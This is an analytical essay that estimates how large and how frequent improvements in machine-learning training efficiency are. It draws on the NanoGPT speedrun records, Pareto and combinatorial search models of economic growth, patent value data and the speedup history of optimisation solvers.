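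With a σ of 1.45, about one step in 18 would be at least ten times the median, compared with about one in 500 with a σ of 0.8. The later records fit the lower value better. Their median gain is about 1 percent, so a σ of 1.45 would imply about three gains of 10 percent or more among records 20 to 77, and there were none. But a few dozen small steps are too few to show how often a very large one might occur.

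### Imported ideas and inventions

METR used an AI model to help classify each record by how hard the idea was to think of and where it came from. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as adjusting a setting or adapting a known method, accounted for roughly 21x of the 31x total speedup, or 88 percent of the gain on a log scale.

Imported ideas, which contestants took directly from a paper or software library, accounted for a 6.7x speedup. Adapted ideas accounted for 3.0x and ideas invented in the contest for 1.6x. These are about 55, 32 and 13 percent of the total log speedup.

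A shallow contribution can depend on deep work done elsewhere. FlexAttention is sophisticated software for computing attention efficiently, but the contestant behind record 12 mainly had to switch to it. The early speedups were large partly because the baseline was outdated and contestants could apply years of published improvements. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

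That one invention was Muon, and its 1.26x speedup accounts for about half of the log gain from all inventions. The other half came from roughly 19 later inventions, which averaged little more than 1 percent each. In a prior for new ideas, these later records deserve more weight than the early catch-up gains.

### Muon's influence outside the contest

The speedup in the record that introduced Muon understates Muon's value, even within the contest. The first version slowed training with extra calculations, which record 6 then split among the chips. Record 4 also improved Muon, and the three steps multiply to a 1.63x speedup. Jordan and colleagues estimate that the usual optimiser needs about 1.5 times as much data as Muon, which adds less than 2 percent to the training time.

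The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two very large Chinese language models, adopted Muon. Even if the proportional gain on each training run is no larger than in the contest, it is worth far more, because those runs cost vastly more than a few minutes on eight chips and many developers can use the same method. FlexAttention, used in record 12, gave a bigger improvement in the contest, but it was already available to everyone, so the record gave other developers little that was new.

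Some of the less famous ideas have spread too. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that many of the latest improvements to his nanochat model came from the contest. A list of improvement sizes doesn't measure this influence, which depends on how many people adopt an idea and how much they spend on training.

### Labour per percentage point

In July 2026, METR estimated how much work the records took. It interviewed two prolific contributors about six records, which had taken 142 hours in total and improved the training time by 9.8 percent, or about 14 hours for each 1 percent. METR also used an AI model to estimate the effort from the code of all the records, which gave 10 hours for each 1 percent. The contributors had reported 1.58 times as many hours for their own records as the model estimated, so METR scaled the 10 hours up to about 16.

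This cost and the average gain per record both stayed roughly steady from record 19 onwards, while the training time halved. The average gain was slightly larger over records 42 to 77 than over records 22 to 41. It would have been about 46 percent smaller if gains had shrunk as fast as they do in video-game speedruns. METR found this stability surprising and doubts that it would last over a wider range.

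Individual records differ widely from the average. One gain of 1.3 percent took 5 hours, while another of 0.3 percent took 16. METR's estimate leaves out general reflection and discussion, on which one contributor to 18 records reported spending about 500 hours over a year, or 28 hours per record. It also excludes the work of researchers whose papers the contestants used. This probably explains why the records before number 19 seem to have taken so little work, about a twelfth as much per 1 percent gain as later ones.

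### Noise and the smallest detectable gain

The latest steps are about as small as the noise in a single training run. djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, describes a record that cut the time by 0.6 seconds to 81.2 seconds. On the team's own machine, removing 30 of the 1,440 training steps saved 1.64 seconds but raised the loss by 0.00375. The loss varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of about 0.0014. At that exchange rate, the noise in one run is worth

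0.0014/0.00375 × 1.64 = 0.6 seconds

or the whole of the new record. Averaging helps, but the team still treated any effect smaller than 0.0014 as undetectable with eight runs. Useful changes worth less than about 0.8 percent can therefore go unnoticed. Contestants do sometimes publish smaller ones. The smallest among the first 41 records was 0.2 percent. But there must be many tiny improvements that nobody bothers to test properly, so the median record is larger than the median useful change.

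Noise caused more trouble when METR let six AI models work on the contest alone, spending up to $10,000 on each. All six appeared to make progress, but when METR reran their solutions, the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. Two newer models kept some of their gains, about 1 percent for GPT-5.5 and 1.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8.

GPT-5.5 had produced about 650 variants. If 650 changes with no real effect each got a single run, with noise of 0.8 percent of the training time, the best result would look about 2.4 percent faster by chance. METR told its agents to confirm promising results with eight runs, which reduces this error but doesn't remove it. The contest's maintainer would also have rejected some of the confirmed gains because they were tuned too closely to the exact target.

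Some AI-driven gains are larger. Yiping Wang (2026) reported in June that the AI developer Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, a gain of 3 percent.

### Failed attempts and bundled ideas

The list of records contains only successes. One contributor spent about three days over Christmas trying some 30 ideas, and the one that worked gave a gain of 3.1 percent. The team behind the 81.2-second record tried a couple of dozen approaches before one worked. If one attempt in 25 leads to a typical late record of 1.4 percent, the average attempt yields less than 0.06 percent. This estimate is optimistic, because neither account includes people who tried for weeks and found nothing.

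A record can also combine several ideas. Record 32 saved just under two seconds. In *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the contributor Larry Dial splits the saving into three unrelated changes worth 0.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds. Dial, who competes as ClassicLarry, later set a record that saved 5.6 seconds. *New Record* (ClassicLarry, 2026) attributes 5.1 of those seconds to a new way of representing pairs of tokens and 0.5 to fixing a bug that an earlier record had introduced.

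The contest's second track, for a model of 350 million parameters, shows how much bundling improvements into one record can distort their apparent sizes. In January 2025, Jordan scaled up the methods from the small track and cut the training time from the baseline's 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, an 11.9x gain in one record. The small track had needed 19 steps for similar progress. If each record counts as one improvement, a single breakthrough appears to supply 93 percent of the larger track's log gain up to April 2025, even though the underlying ideas were much the same as the small track's.

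All but two or three of the eight largest steps in the table combine several changes, so the sizes of those steps overstate the effect of any single idea. The distribution of improvements from individual ideas therefore probably has a thinner tail than the distribution of improvements between records.

### A very small model

The transfer to the second track is also evidence that the gains aren't peculiar to one model size. The small track had reached 15.0x by then, so the second track's 11.9x preserves 91 percent of the log gain. In an earlier, less favourable test, Jordan and colleagues scaled the October 2024 version up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched GPT-2's score on a reasoning test 2.5 times more cheaply than Karpathy had. The small track's gain was then 3.4x to 3.8x, so roughly 70 percent of the log gain survived. Jordan and colleagues expect some of the methods not to scale,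 especially those that impose extra structure on the network.

Such short runs also penalise methods that would suit longer ones. djdumpling's team expected to save about three seconds by starting with short passages of text and lengthening them in stages. Each change of length forced the software to recompile the program, which took more time than the method saved. In a run lasting months, the delay would hardly matter. Several newer optimisers failed because they need more than 1,500 steps to warm up, which is more than the whole run has.

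The contest therefore selects for improvements that immediately help a small Transformer. Gundlach finds no technique in it whose gain clearly grows with compute, as the Transformer's did. The contest's steps may be a fair sample of developers' routine refinements, but they are a poor guide to how often changes like the Transformer occur.

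## Growth models in which ideas are random draws

Most attempts in the NanoGPT contest fail, and only the fastest code so far counts. Economists have modelled research in general the same way, with each attempt drawing a technique of random productivity and producers using only the best one so far. The tail of the productivity distribution determines how large the improvements are and how quickly they become harder to find, so we might be able to estimate how fat that tail is from data on economic growth.

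### Sugar cane and the search model

The idea grew out of a study of sugar-cane breeding. Breeders cross plants, grow thousands of seedlings with unpredictable yields, and keep the best. Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, illustrate this with yields that follow an exponential distribution above some minimum. If the average plant yields 1/λ more than the minimum, the best of n plants will on average exceed the minimum by

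(1/λ) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

Suppose 1/λ is 10 tonnes per hectare. The best of 10 plants then averages 29 tonnes above the minimum, the best of 100 averages 52, and the best of 1,000 averages 75. Each extra 23 tonnes requires testing ten times as many plants.

A breeding station in Barbados had diminishing returns too. Between 1929 and 1939, it tested about 1,800 seedlings from a new programme of deliberate crosses for each of the first five commercial varieties, and about 2,700 for each of the next nine. An older programme, which crossed plants at random, needed 13,000 seedlings per commercial variety in the same years.

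In the model, testing costs money, so applied research stops once the expected gain from another trial is less than its cost. Basic research can prevent this by shifting the whole distribution upwards. If it does so at a constant rate, and breeders run a constant number of trials, yields eventually rise at the same rate as the distribution. Extra trials narrow the gap between theory and practice but don't speed up long-run growth.

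### Records and steps with Pareto draws

Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) used a search model to explain why American patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant for four decades while research employment rose sixfold. An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), gives the full mathematics.

Suppose a new technique's productivity exceeds x with probability x^(−α), which is a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1. Out of N draws, an average of N × x^(−α) will exceed x. Setting this equal to one gives

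x = N^(1/α)

which is roughly the level of the best draw. Ten times as many draws therefore multiply the best by 10^(1/α).

The number of records doesn't depend on the distribution at all, as long as the draws are independent and ties are impossible. Each of the first n draws is equally likely to be the best of them, so the nth draw sets a record with probability 1/n. The expected number of records in N draws is

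1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N ≈ ln N + 0.577

A thousand draws produce about 7.5 records, and a million produce about 14.4.

The size of each step does depend on the distribution. If the current record is y, the chance that a draw which beats it does so by a factor of more than r is

P(X > ry | X > y) = (ry)^(−α) / y^(−α) = r^(−α)

The ratio of a new record to the old one is therefore Pareto with the same index α, however high the old record was. The log gain exceeds g with probability e^(−αg), so log gains follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. A step with exactly the average log gain multiplies productivity by e^(1/α), called the typical step in this table:

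| α | Median step | Typical step | One step in ten exceeds | Increase in total draws needed to double the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7x | 4.2x | 27x | 1.6x |
| 2 | 1.41x | 1.65x | 3.2x | 4x |
| 10 | 1.07x | 1.11x | 1.26x | 1,024x |

With an index of 0.7, the steps have an infinite mean, yet the average log gain is only 1.43.

If log gains follow an exponential distribution, the largest tenth of them supplies 33 percent of the progress, whatever the value of α. The top tenth has about the same share in records 22 to 41 of the NanoGPT contest, where σ is 0.83. Pareto draws would therefore produce about the observed inequality between steps, but other models could too.

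### Why steady growth needs more and more research

If K is the total number of draws so far, the best technique has a productivity of about K^(1/α), so

growth rate of productivity = growth rate of K / α

With a constant number of researchers, K rises by the same amount each year, so its growth rate falls. After t years, productivity grows at a rate of 1/(αt). With α = 2, that is 5 percent a year after 10 years and 1 percent after 50. Steady growth requires K, and hence the number of researchers, to grow exponentially.

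If the number of researchers grows at a constant percentage rate, so does the total number of draws, K. Records then arrive at a steady pace, because their number depends on ln K. This matches the American data. Kortum reasoned that if patents arrive steadily and productivity grows steadily, the average patent must raise productivity by a constant percentage. He concluded that researchers draw from a Pareto distribution, because it is the only one in which the average percentage improvement doesn't depend on how advanced the technology already is.

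Research productivity, meaning the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, falls steadily in this model. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports such declines in a range of industries, products and companies. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The chip example fits the direction of Kortum's model but not its step sizes. At one doubling every two years, density doubles about 20 times in four decades, while research effort grows 18-fold. The growth formula then gives

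α = ln 18 / (20 × ln 2) = 0.21

and a typical step of about 120x, once every 14 years or so. Chips have improved in far smaller and more frequent steps. Researchers must have been building on earlier designs, or drawing from a distribution that kept improving, as in Evenson and Kislev's model with basic research.

Whether ideas are getting harder to find also depends on the measure. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions using percentage growth per researcher as the benchmark. Twenty doublings multiply transistor density by about a million, so the last doubling adds far more transistors per researcher than the first, even with 18 times as many researchers. For algorithms, the percentage benchmark is the relevant one because compute-equivalent gain is also a proportional measure.

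### Steady growth from thin tails

Kortum's argument for a Pareto tail assumes that the number of draws grows only as fast as the number of researchers. But many new ideas are combinations of old ones, and the number of combinations grows much faster. In a growth model the economist Martin Weitzman built on this fact in 1998, combinations become so numerous that their supply stops limiting growth, which then depends on how many of them people can process.

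*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) combines the two approaches. Each idea is a recipe that either includes or excludes each of N ingredients, so there are 2^N recipes. Researchers learn how productive every recipe is and use the best one.

Suppose these productivities follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/θ, which has a thin tail. The best of K draws is then about (ln K)/θ. With K = 2^N this becomes

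N × ln 2 / θ

so doubling the number of ingredients doubles productivity. Going from 10 ingredients to 20 raises the number of recipes from about a thousand to about a million. If the number of ingredients grows by 3 percent a year, productivity does too, without a Pareto tail.

The rate at which ingredients arrive matters. If researchers add only one a year, the number of recipes doubles annually. That is ordinary exponential growth, so steady productivity growth again needs Pareto draws. A model by Daron Acemoglu and Pablo Azar assumes both this rate and Pareto draws.

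Jones also worked out how the best draw rises under other distributions. Here "combinatorial" means that K = 2^N and N itself grows exponentially.

| Distribution of productivity | Best of K draws rises with | Growth in K needed for steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| Log-Pareto, α = 1 | roughly e^K | Linear |
| Pareto | K^(1/α) | Exponential |
| Lognormal | e^(c√ln K), for a constant c | Between exponential and combinatorial |
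| Exponential | ln K | Combinatorial |
| Normal | √ln K | Combinatorial |
| Gompertz (a very thin tail) | ln ln K | Faster than combinatorial |

Growth can be steady with almost any tail if the number of draws grows at the right speed. With a log-Pareto distribution, in which the logarithm of productivity follows a Pareto distribution, growth can be steady even if the number of researchers is constant. Jones considers that case unrealistic, partly because it implies much greater inequality between companies than exists.

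The sizes of individual improvements are more informative than growth rates. With exponential draws, a new record exceeds the old one by 1/θ on average, however high the old one was. The percentage gain therefore shrinks as technology advances, from about 14 percent with 10 ingredients to 1.4 percent with 100. Growth stays steady because records become more frequent.

Lognormal draws are harder to distinguish from Pareto draws. With σ = 1, the typical step shrinks only from about 1.32x after a thousand draws to 1.22x after a million. Because a lognormal distribution fit many of the patent and citation datasets about as well as a Pareto distribution or better, steps that look constant over a few dozen records are weak evidence for a Pareto tail.

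### Patent counts as a test

As research grows, the yearly number of patents stays constant in Kortum's model but rises exponentially in Jones's, because each patent in Jones's model is a smaller percentage improvement.

Kortum's prediction held for much of the twentieth century. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. In 2019 they received 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Jones calculates that if each patent still brought the same percentage improvement, economic growth should have become about eight times as fast.

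Changes in patent law may have made patents easier to get, but other evidence suggests that the number of ideas has grown. Patenting rose in 121 of 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990, before most of the surge. The number of "breakthrough" patents, which Kelly and colleagues identified from the patents' wording, increased more than 20-fold over the twentieth century. Jones also cites Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, who found that the share of American patents based on a new combination of technologies rose from 50 percent in the 1800s to over 75 percent in recent decades.

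These counts favour Jones's model but don't rule out a Pareto tail. Kortum assumes a fixed number of products, each with its own record. If the number of products grows, patent counts can rise even though the average step for each product stays the same.

In Jones's model, the best technique's percentage lead over the second best shrinks towards zero as technology advances. Profit margins and productivity differences between products should then disappear, which hasn't happened. Jones says that a model with thin tails needs another explanation for why they persist.

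It's also hard to see how researchers could evaluate so many recipes. A hundred ingredients make about 10³⁰ combinations. Jones suggests that people can quickly reject most of the bad ones, the way a chess grandmaster ignores most possible moves. But if researchers can screen ideas without testing them, the ideas they test are not random draws.

### Are the draws independent?

Both models assume that attempts are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which implies that the expected number of records in N attempts grows as ln N. The records that Yin and Wang counted accumulate faster than that.

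The NanoGPT contest has produced far more records than the rule predicts. Contestants' accounts suggest roughly 25 attempts per record, or about 2,000 attempts for 77 records. Independent draws would have produced about eight records in 2,000 attempts, and would have needed about 10³³ attempts to produce 77.

Even the sugar-cane data fit the model of independent draws poorly. The new programme in Barbados used about 9,000 seedlings to find its first five varieties and another 24,300 to find the next nine. If the seedlings were independent draws, an average of only 1.3 of those 24,300 would be better than every earlier one. The comparison is loose, because a variety can succeed commercially without being the best so far, for example by suiting a different soil.

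Breeders also reuse their successes as parents, which changes the distribution that later breeders draw from. Evenson and Kislev examined this "recharge" in a later study of new crop varieties in developing countries, *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution* (2005). International breeding centres employed less than 5 percent of the scientists but made the crosses behind 36 percent of the varieties and supplied a parent for another 20 percent.

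Evenson and Kislev's estimates for five crops imply that doubling the number of national breeders adds about 3.4 varieties per decade in a country with no earlier modern varieties to build on, and about 6.0 in one that has already released 19 varieties from the international centres. This is decent evidence that the distribution shifts, but it is little evidence about the tail, because the study counts varieties instead of measuring how much each one improved yields.

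A simple change to the model allows for building on earlier work. Suppose each attempt produces a technique whose productivity is the current best, times 0.2, times a Pareto draw with α = 2. The attempt beats the current best if the draw exceeds 5, which has a probability of 5^(−2), or 4 percent, however advanced the technology is. A constant number of researchers can therefore sustain steady growth. The typical step is still 1.65x, as with draws from a fixed distribution.

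Step sizes alone therefore can't show whether researchers start afresh or build on the current best, but the number of failures between records can. This difference matters more for forecasting algorithmic progress than the exact value of α, because each attempt is less likely than the last to set a record if researchers keep drawing from a fixed distribution, but not necessarily if they build on the current best.

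Attempts can also be correlated, since recipes that share most of their ingredients probably perform similarly. Jones leaves this case for later work but expects his result to hold if the correlation fades quickly. Correlation reduces the effective number of draws. A million attempts consisting of 1,000 groups of near-identical ideas are equivalent to only about 1,000 independent draws. With α = 2, the best would be about 32 times the minimum instead of 1,000 times.

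*Economic Growth and the Rise of Large Firms* (Chen, 2026) extends these models by dropping the fixed distribution. Companies instead improve by copying a randomly chosen company that is more productive than they are. If productivity starts out Pareto-distributed, it stays that way, but its tail index k falls towards 1. Output per person is proportional to k/(k − 1), so a fall in k from 1.10 to 1.05 raises output by a factor of 1.9. Chen estimated k from company sizes and found that this formula closely tracked American growth from 1978 to 2019.

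In Chen's model, the tail index results from growth and changes with it, so an index from one decade would be wrong for the next. But the model explains how techniques spread, not how they are invented, since the best techniques that companies will ever copy already exist at the start.

### Productivity and profit have different tails

The α in these models describes how productive a technique is, not how much money it makes. In Kortum's model, the owner of the best technique sets a price just low enough to keep customers from switching to the second best. If the best is r times as good, the owner's profit is a share

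1 − 1/r

of what customers spend. A 1.65x step earns 39 percent of spending, a 4.2x step 76 percent and a 100x step 99 percent. The share can't exceed 100 percent, so yearly profits have no heavy tail even though the steps are Pareto. Very unequal profits would have to come from markets of very different sizes, which Kortum leaves out.

Growth data confirm that the index for financial returns, about 0.7, shouldn't be used for productivity. The number of American industrial researchers grew by 3.6 percent a year between 1957 and 1989. With an index of 0.7, the growth formula would give productivity growth of 3.6/0.7, or 5.1 percent a year. Actual productivity growth, measured as growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain, was 2.0 percent a year in manufacturing and 1.3 percent in private business as a whole.

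In Kortum's model, those rates imply indices of 1.8 and 2.8, with typical steps of 1.7x and 1.4x. Both estimates assume that research caused all of the growth. Statistical studies of research spending attribute much less of the growth to research, which implies an index of 10 or more and typical steps of at most 1.1x.

Higher indices fit actual research spending better. Research used about 3.3 percent of resources, but with an index of 2.8, large improvements are so common that the model predicts at least four times that share. With an index between 10 and 20, the predicted share is close to the actual one, but research then explains at most 0.4 percentage points of annual growth. Kortum also suggests that imitators may take much of an inventor's profit, in which case companies would do little research even if the index were low.

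## Converting dollar values into gains in compute efficiency

An invention's dollar value depends on its market as well as its technical merit, so a forecaster of machine-learning improvements needs to know how much of the inequality in dollar values comes from merit.

For an invention that makes an existing process cheaper, the private value is roughly

V = (1 − 1/g) × M × k × T

where g is the technical gain (the factor by which costs fall), M is yearly spending on the process, k is the share of the saving that the owner keeps, and T is the number of years the advantage lasts. Suppose an invention cuts costs by 10 percent in an industry that spends $1 billion a year, and its owner keeps 30 percent of the saving for eight years. It is worth $240 million. An invention that halves costs in a $10 million industry, on the same terms, is worth $12 million. The second is a far better piece of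 engineering, but it has a twentieth of the value.

### How market size can produce the whole tail

When independent factors multiply, the one with the fattest tail determines the tail of the product. Mathematicians call this Breiman's lemma. Let X have a power-law tail with index α, and let Y be an independent positive factor with a thinner tail. Then for large x

P(XY > x) ≈ E[Y^α] × P(X > x)

The product of X and Y has the same tail index as X, and Y only changes the height of the tail. Breiman first stated this result for indices from 0 to 1, and later work extended it to higher indices (Cui and Wang, 2024, *A Breiman's theorem for conditional dependent random vector*).

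Suppose Y is 0.5. The product XY then exceeds $1 billion only if X exceeds $2 billion. If X has a Pareto distribution with exponent α, doubling any threshold multiplies the chance of exceeding it by 2^(−α), so the tail gets lower but keeps its slope. For other values of Y the factor is Y^α, and averaging over them gives E[Y^α].

Here is an invented example. Lifetime spending on the processes that inventions improve follows a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.7 and a minimum of $1 million. A third of inventions save 5 percent of that spending, a third save 20 percent and a third save 50 percent, which are gains of 1.05x, 1.25x and 2x. Owners keep the whole saving. E[Y^0.7] is then 0.354, and the values come out as follows:

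| Value above | Share of inventions |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.4% |
| $1 billion | 0.28% |
| $10 billion | 0.056% |

Each tenfold increase in the value threshold cuts the share of inventions above it by a factor of five, as an index of 0.7 implies, even though no invention improves compute efficiency by more than 2x. Larger efficiency gains are only moderately overrepresented among the valuable inventions. Above any of these thresholds, 58 percent of the inventions are 2x gains and 12 percent are 1.05x gains.

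The lemma makes it hard to infer the distribution of technical gains from dollar values. If the factors are independent, a dollar index of 0.7 shows only that technical gains have an index of at least 0.7 or no power-law tail at all. *Regularly Varying Functions* (Jessen and Mikosch, 2006) even cites an example in which a product has a power-law tail and neither of its two factors does.

Market size may not fully explain the heavy tail of patent values, though. In the formula for cost-cutting inventions, the fraction saved and the owner's share can't exceed 1, and a patent lasts about 20 years. The value is therefore at most about 20 times yearly spending, so its tail can't be fatter than that of market size, whether or not the factors are independent. American company sizes have a tail index close to 1. If markets are no more unequal than companies, the index for patents should be at least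 about 1, not 0.7. Either the markets for inventions are more unequal than companies, or the most valuable patents created new markets instead of cutting costs, or the true index is higher than 0.7. The last is quite plausible, because a lognormal distribution can produce an estimate of 0.7 over the range of the data.

If an invention's value is the product of independent lognormal factors, the variances of the factors' logarithms add up to the variance of the value's logarithm. The German patent survey had a σ of 2.46, or a variance of 6.05. Suppose the owner's share and the duration each have a σ of 0.7. If market size has a σ of 1.5, the fraction saved must have a σ of about 1.7, and the top tenth of inventions would account for 65 percent of the total technical saving. If market size has a σ of 2.2, the fraction saved has a σ of about 0.5, and the top tenth's share is 21 percent. A modest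 change in the assumed spread of market sizes therefore changes the estimate from very unequal technical gains to fairly even ones.

### What a training improvement saves

For a training run, g is the compute-equivalent gain. If a lab would have spent a budget B to train a model, a gain of g lets it train an equally good one for B/g and saves

B(1 − 1/g)

On a budget of $1 billion, a 1.2x gain saves $167 million, a 2x gain saves $500 million and a 10x gain saves $900 million. On a budget of $1 million, a 1.2x gain saves $167,000. The saving depends far more on the budget than on the size of the gain, because going from 1.2x to 10x raises the saving only 5.4-fold.

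Inferring an efficiency gain from the dollars it saved is unreliable. A saving of $167 million could come from a 1.2x gain on $1 billion of compute or a 6x gain on $200 million. Even with a known budget of $1 billion, a saving of $850 million implies a 6.7x gain and a saving of $950 million implies 20x, so small errors in the measured saving become large errors in the gain. The saving also depends on the order of discoveries. If a lab with a $1 billion budget finds three 2x improvements and keeps training equally good models, the first saves $500 million, the second $250 million and the third $125 million, though all three have the same log gain.

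When training becomes more efficient, labs often train a stronger model on the same budget rather than spend less. Epoch AI describes such a lab as having more "effective compute", which is its actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. With a 10x gain, $1 billion buys training that would have cost $10 billion before.

We can still put limits on what this gain is worth. After the discovery, the lab could have trained the old model for $100 million and chose not to, so the gain is worth at least the $900 million it would have saved. Before the discovery, the lab could have bought the stronger model for an extra $9 billion and chose not to, so the gain is worth at most $9 billion. This upper limit fails if the lab wanted to spend more but couldn't get the money or the chips. For a training budget B and a g-fold gain in compute efficiency, the value lies between B(1 − 1/g) and B(g − 1).

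The natural logarithm of g falls between these limits. If revenue rises by the same amount with every doubling of effective compute, the most profitable budget stays the same after a gain, and the gain is worth exactly B × ln g. The table gives all three values for a $1 billion budget.

| Gain | Money saved, B(1 − 1/g) | B × ln g | Extra compute, B(g − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05x | $48 million | $49 million | $50 million |
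| 1.2x | $167 million | $182 million | $200 million |
| 2x | $500 million | $693 million | $1 billion |
| 10x | $900 million | $2.3 billion | $9 billion |

The choice hardly matters for ordinary improvements, but it matters a lot for the rare large ones that a forecaster would most like to use the dollar data to help predict.

Evidence about AI capabilities doesn't settle which column is right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines many tests into one capability score, and finds that the score rises roughly with the logarithm of how long a person would need for the tasks a model can do. The leading models gained about 0.55 points a year, which corresponds to tasks 7.6 times as long. If the score also rises with the logarithm of effective compute, and revenue rises linearly with the score, value is proportional to ln g. If revenue instead rises linearly with task length, value rises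 as a power of g, and large gains are worth much more.

### Three ways to turn a dollar tail into gains

Suppose that every invention has the same market, owner's share and duration, so that differences in technical gains alone produce the heavy tail in dollar values. What would a tail index of 0.7 imply about g?

If value is proportional to g, then g also has an index of 0.7. With a minimum of 1x, the median gain is 2.7x and a fifth of gains exceed 10x. Each new record among draws from this distribution typically beats the previous one by a factor of e^(1/0.7), or 4.2x. The 76 steps in the NanoGPT contest averaged about 1.05x and together made training 31 times faster. At 4.2x each, they would have made it about 10⁴⁷ times faster.

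This approach still fails if value rises faster with g. As Jessen and Mikosch explain, raising a variable to the power p divides its tail index by p, so if value is proportional to g^p, the index of g is 0.7p. For typical steps to be as small as 1.05x, p must be about 30, and a 2x gain would then be worth more than 100 million times as much as a 1.05x gain.

Part of the problem is that "proportional to g" gives a positive value to a gain of 1x, which is no improvement. Using g − 1 fixes this and leaves the far tail unchanged. The table compares the results, with the median for the last two rows set at 1.5 percent, roughly the NanoGPT median.

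| Value proportional to | Median gain | Above 2x | Above 10x | Above 1,000x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 2.7x | 62% | 20% | 0.8% |
| g − 1 | 1.015x | 2.6% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| ln g | 1.015x | 3.4% | 1.5% | 0.7% |

The last two rows are much harder to reject. They predict two or three gains above 2x in 76 steps, and the contest had none. If the steps were independent, that would happen 13 percent of the time with g − 1 and 7 percent with ln g.

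The logarithmic version has other problems because it gives log gains a tail index of 0.7. Nearly half of all gains above 10x would then exceed 1,000x. InstructGPT's gain was that large, but only at following instructions. On average, the largest of many improvements would also supply at least 30 percent of the total log gain, but the largest NanoGPT step supplied 11 percent.

If value is proportional to money saved, the assumption of equal markets fails, because no saving can exceed the budget. The heavy tail in dollar values must then come from budgets, and by Breiman's lemma its index of 0.7 is the tail index of budgets. The index therefore doesn't limit how small or large the gain g can be. It would still be 0.7 if every gain were below 1.1x, or if one idea in ten cut training compute by a factor of a million.

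The dollar index is therefore a poor guide to gains under any of these mappings. The first mapping fails badly, and the logarithmic one has an implausible tail. The mapping based on money saved is the easiest to defend because it is simple accounting, but it does not determine g.

### Copying and the share that inventors keep

Patents and training methods also differ in how much of the value the owner captures and for how long. A patent can protect an invention for 20 years, but the developers of Kimi K2 could adopt the Muon optimiser without buying anything from its inventors. A data set of licence fees or patent sales would not include a method like Muon.

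Secret methods may not stay exclusive for long either. In late 2025, the ten best models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* were within about 0.2 points of each other, or roughly four months of progress. If rivals copy a method in four months, a lab that spends $1 billion a year on training saves about $56 million from a 1.2x gain before they catch up, compared with $1.67 billion over ten years of exclusive use. After that, the lab keeps saving money, but so do its rivals, and competition may pass the savings on to customers. Four months is only a rough guide to how long copying takes, because labs can reach similar capabilities by different methods.

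*Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) concludes that innovators in American business capture only a minuscule fraction of the social returns to innovation. An earlier version of the study put the share at about 2.2 percent, which would make the average innovation worth about 45 times as much to society as to its owner.

If private value were always 2.2 percent of social value, the two would have the same tail index. The indices differ if the share depends on how valuable the invention is. Suppose rivals try harder to copy the best inventions, so that private value rises only as social value to the power 0.7. A private index of 0.7 then corresponds to a social index of 0.49, a heavier tail. If the best inventions are instead better protected, the social tail is thinner than the private one. We can't tell from an economy-wide average which is true. Even social value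 depends partly on the size of the market.

A product's revenue can be a terrible estimate of the size of the technical advance behind it. An extreme case comes from linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a new method for it, and AT&T built a commercial system around the method. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, calls AT&T's attempt largely unsuccessful. But other researchers connected Karmarkar's work to older ideas and developed the barrier algorithms that are now often the fastest on large problems. The renewed interest in linear programming also helped improve the older simplex algorithm.

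### Efficiency data from other algorithms

Researchers have measured improvements to many other algorithms directly, as the factor by which computation falls. These measurements are a better guide to machine-learning improvements than dollar values are, because they need no adjustment for market size.

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) is the broadest survey. It used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 algorithm families, each containing all the algorithms for one problem, such as sorting a list. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year. Improvements were large but rare, averaging only 1.44 per family after the first algorithm.

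One of their examples is the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first algorithm needed about n³ operations for a list of n numbers, and later ones needed n², n log n and finally n. For a million numbers, those three steps are gains of 1,000,000x, about 50,000x and about 20x. For a thousand numbers, they are 1,000x, 100x and 10x. The gain therefore has to be reported with the problem size, as with training improvements that depend on scale.

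These steps are a poor sample for a prior on training improvements, because Sherry and Thompson count an improvement only if it changes how the number of operations grows with n. A change that saves the same percentage at every size doesn't count, even if it saves 90 percent. They also exclude approximate methods, which rules out training a neural network. Some of the families without progress already had the best possible algorithm, so they aren't evidence of failed attempts. Still, the survey shows that gains of a thousandfold or more happen in algorithms, mostly where the first method was very inefficient on large inputs.

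Developing commercial solvers for linear and mixed-integer programming is more like language-model training, since developers combine many techniques and judge them by speed on real problems. (In mixed-integer programming, some quantities must be whole numbers.) Bixby, who helped create the solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, ran twelve versions of CPLEX on 1,892 mixed-integer models using identical machines. The speedups between successive versions multiply to more than 29,000x. Two stood out, at nearly 5.5x and over 10x, and the other nine averaged about 2x.

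Those two steps supplied about 39 percent of the log gain, compared with 18 percent if all eleven steps had been equal. A lognormal distribution this unequal has a σ of about 0.6, which is close to the 0.8 within each period of the NanoGPT contest and far below the 2.46 for the dollar values of German patents.

Eleven steps are a small sample, and each version combined many ideas, which evens out the differences between versions. Combining ideas can also create a jump: the 10x step came in 1998, when the developers systematically added ideas from about thirty years of research that commercial solvers had mostly ignored. The σ of individual ideas could therefore be quite different from the σ of these steps.

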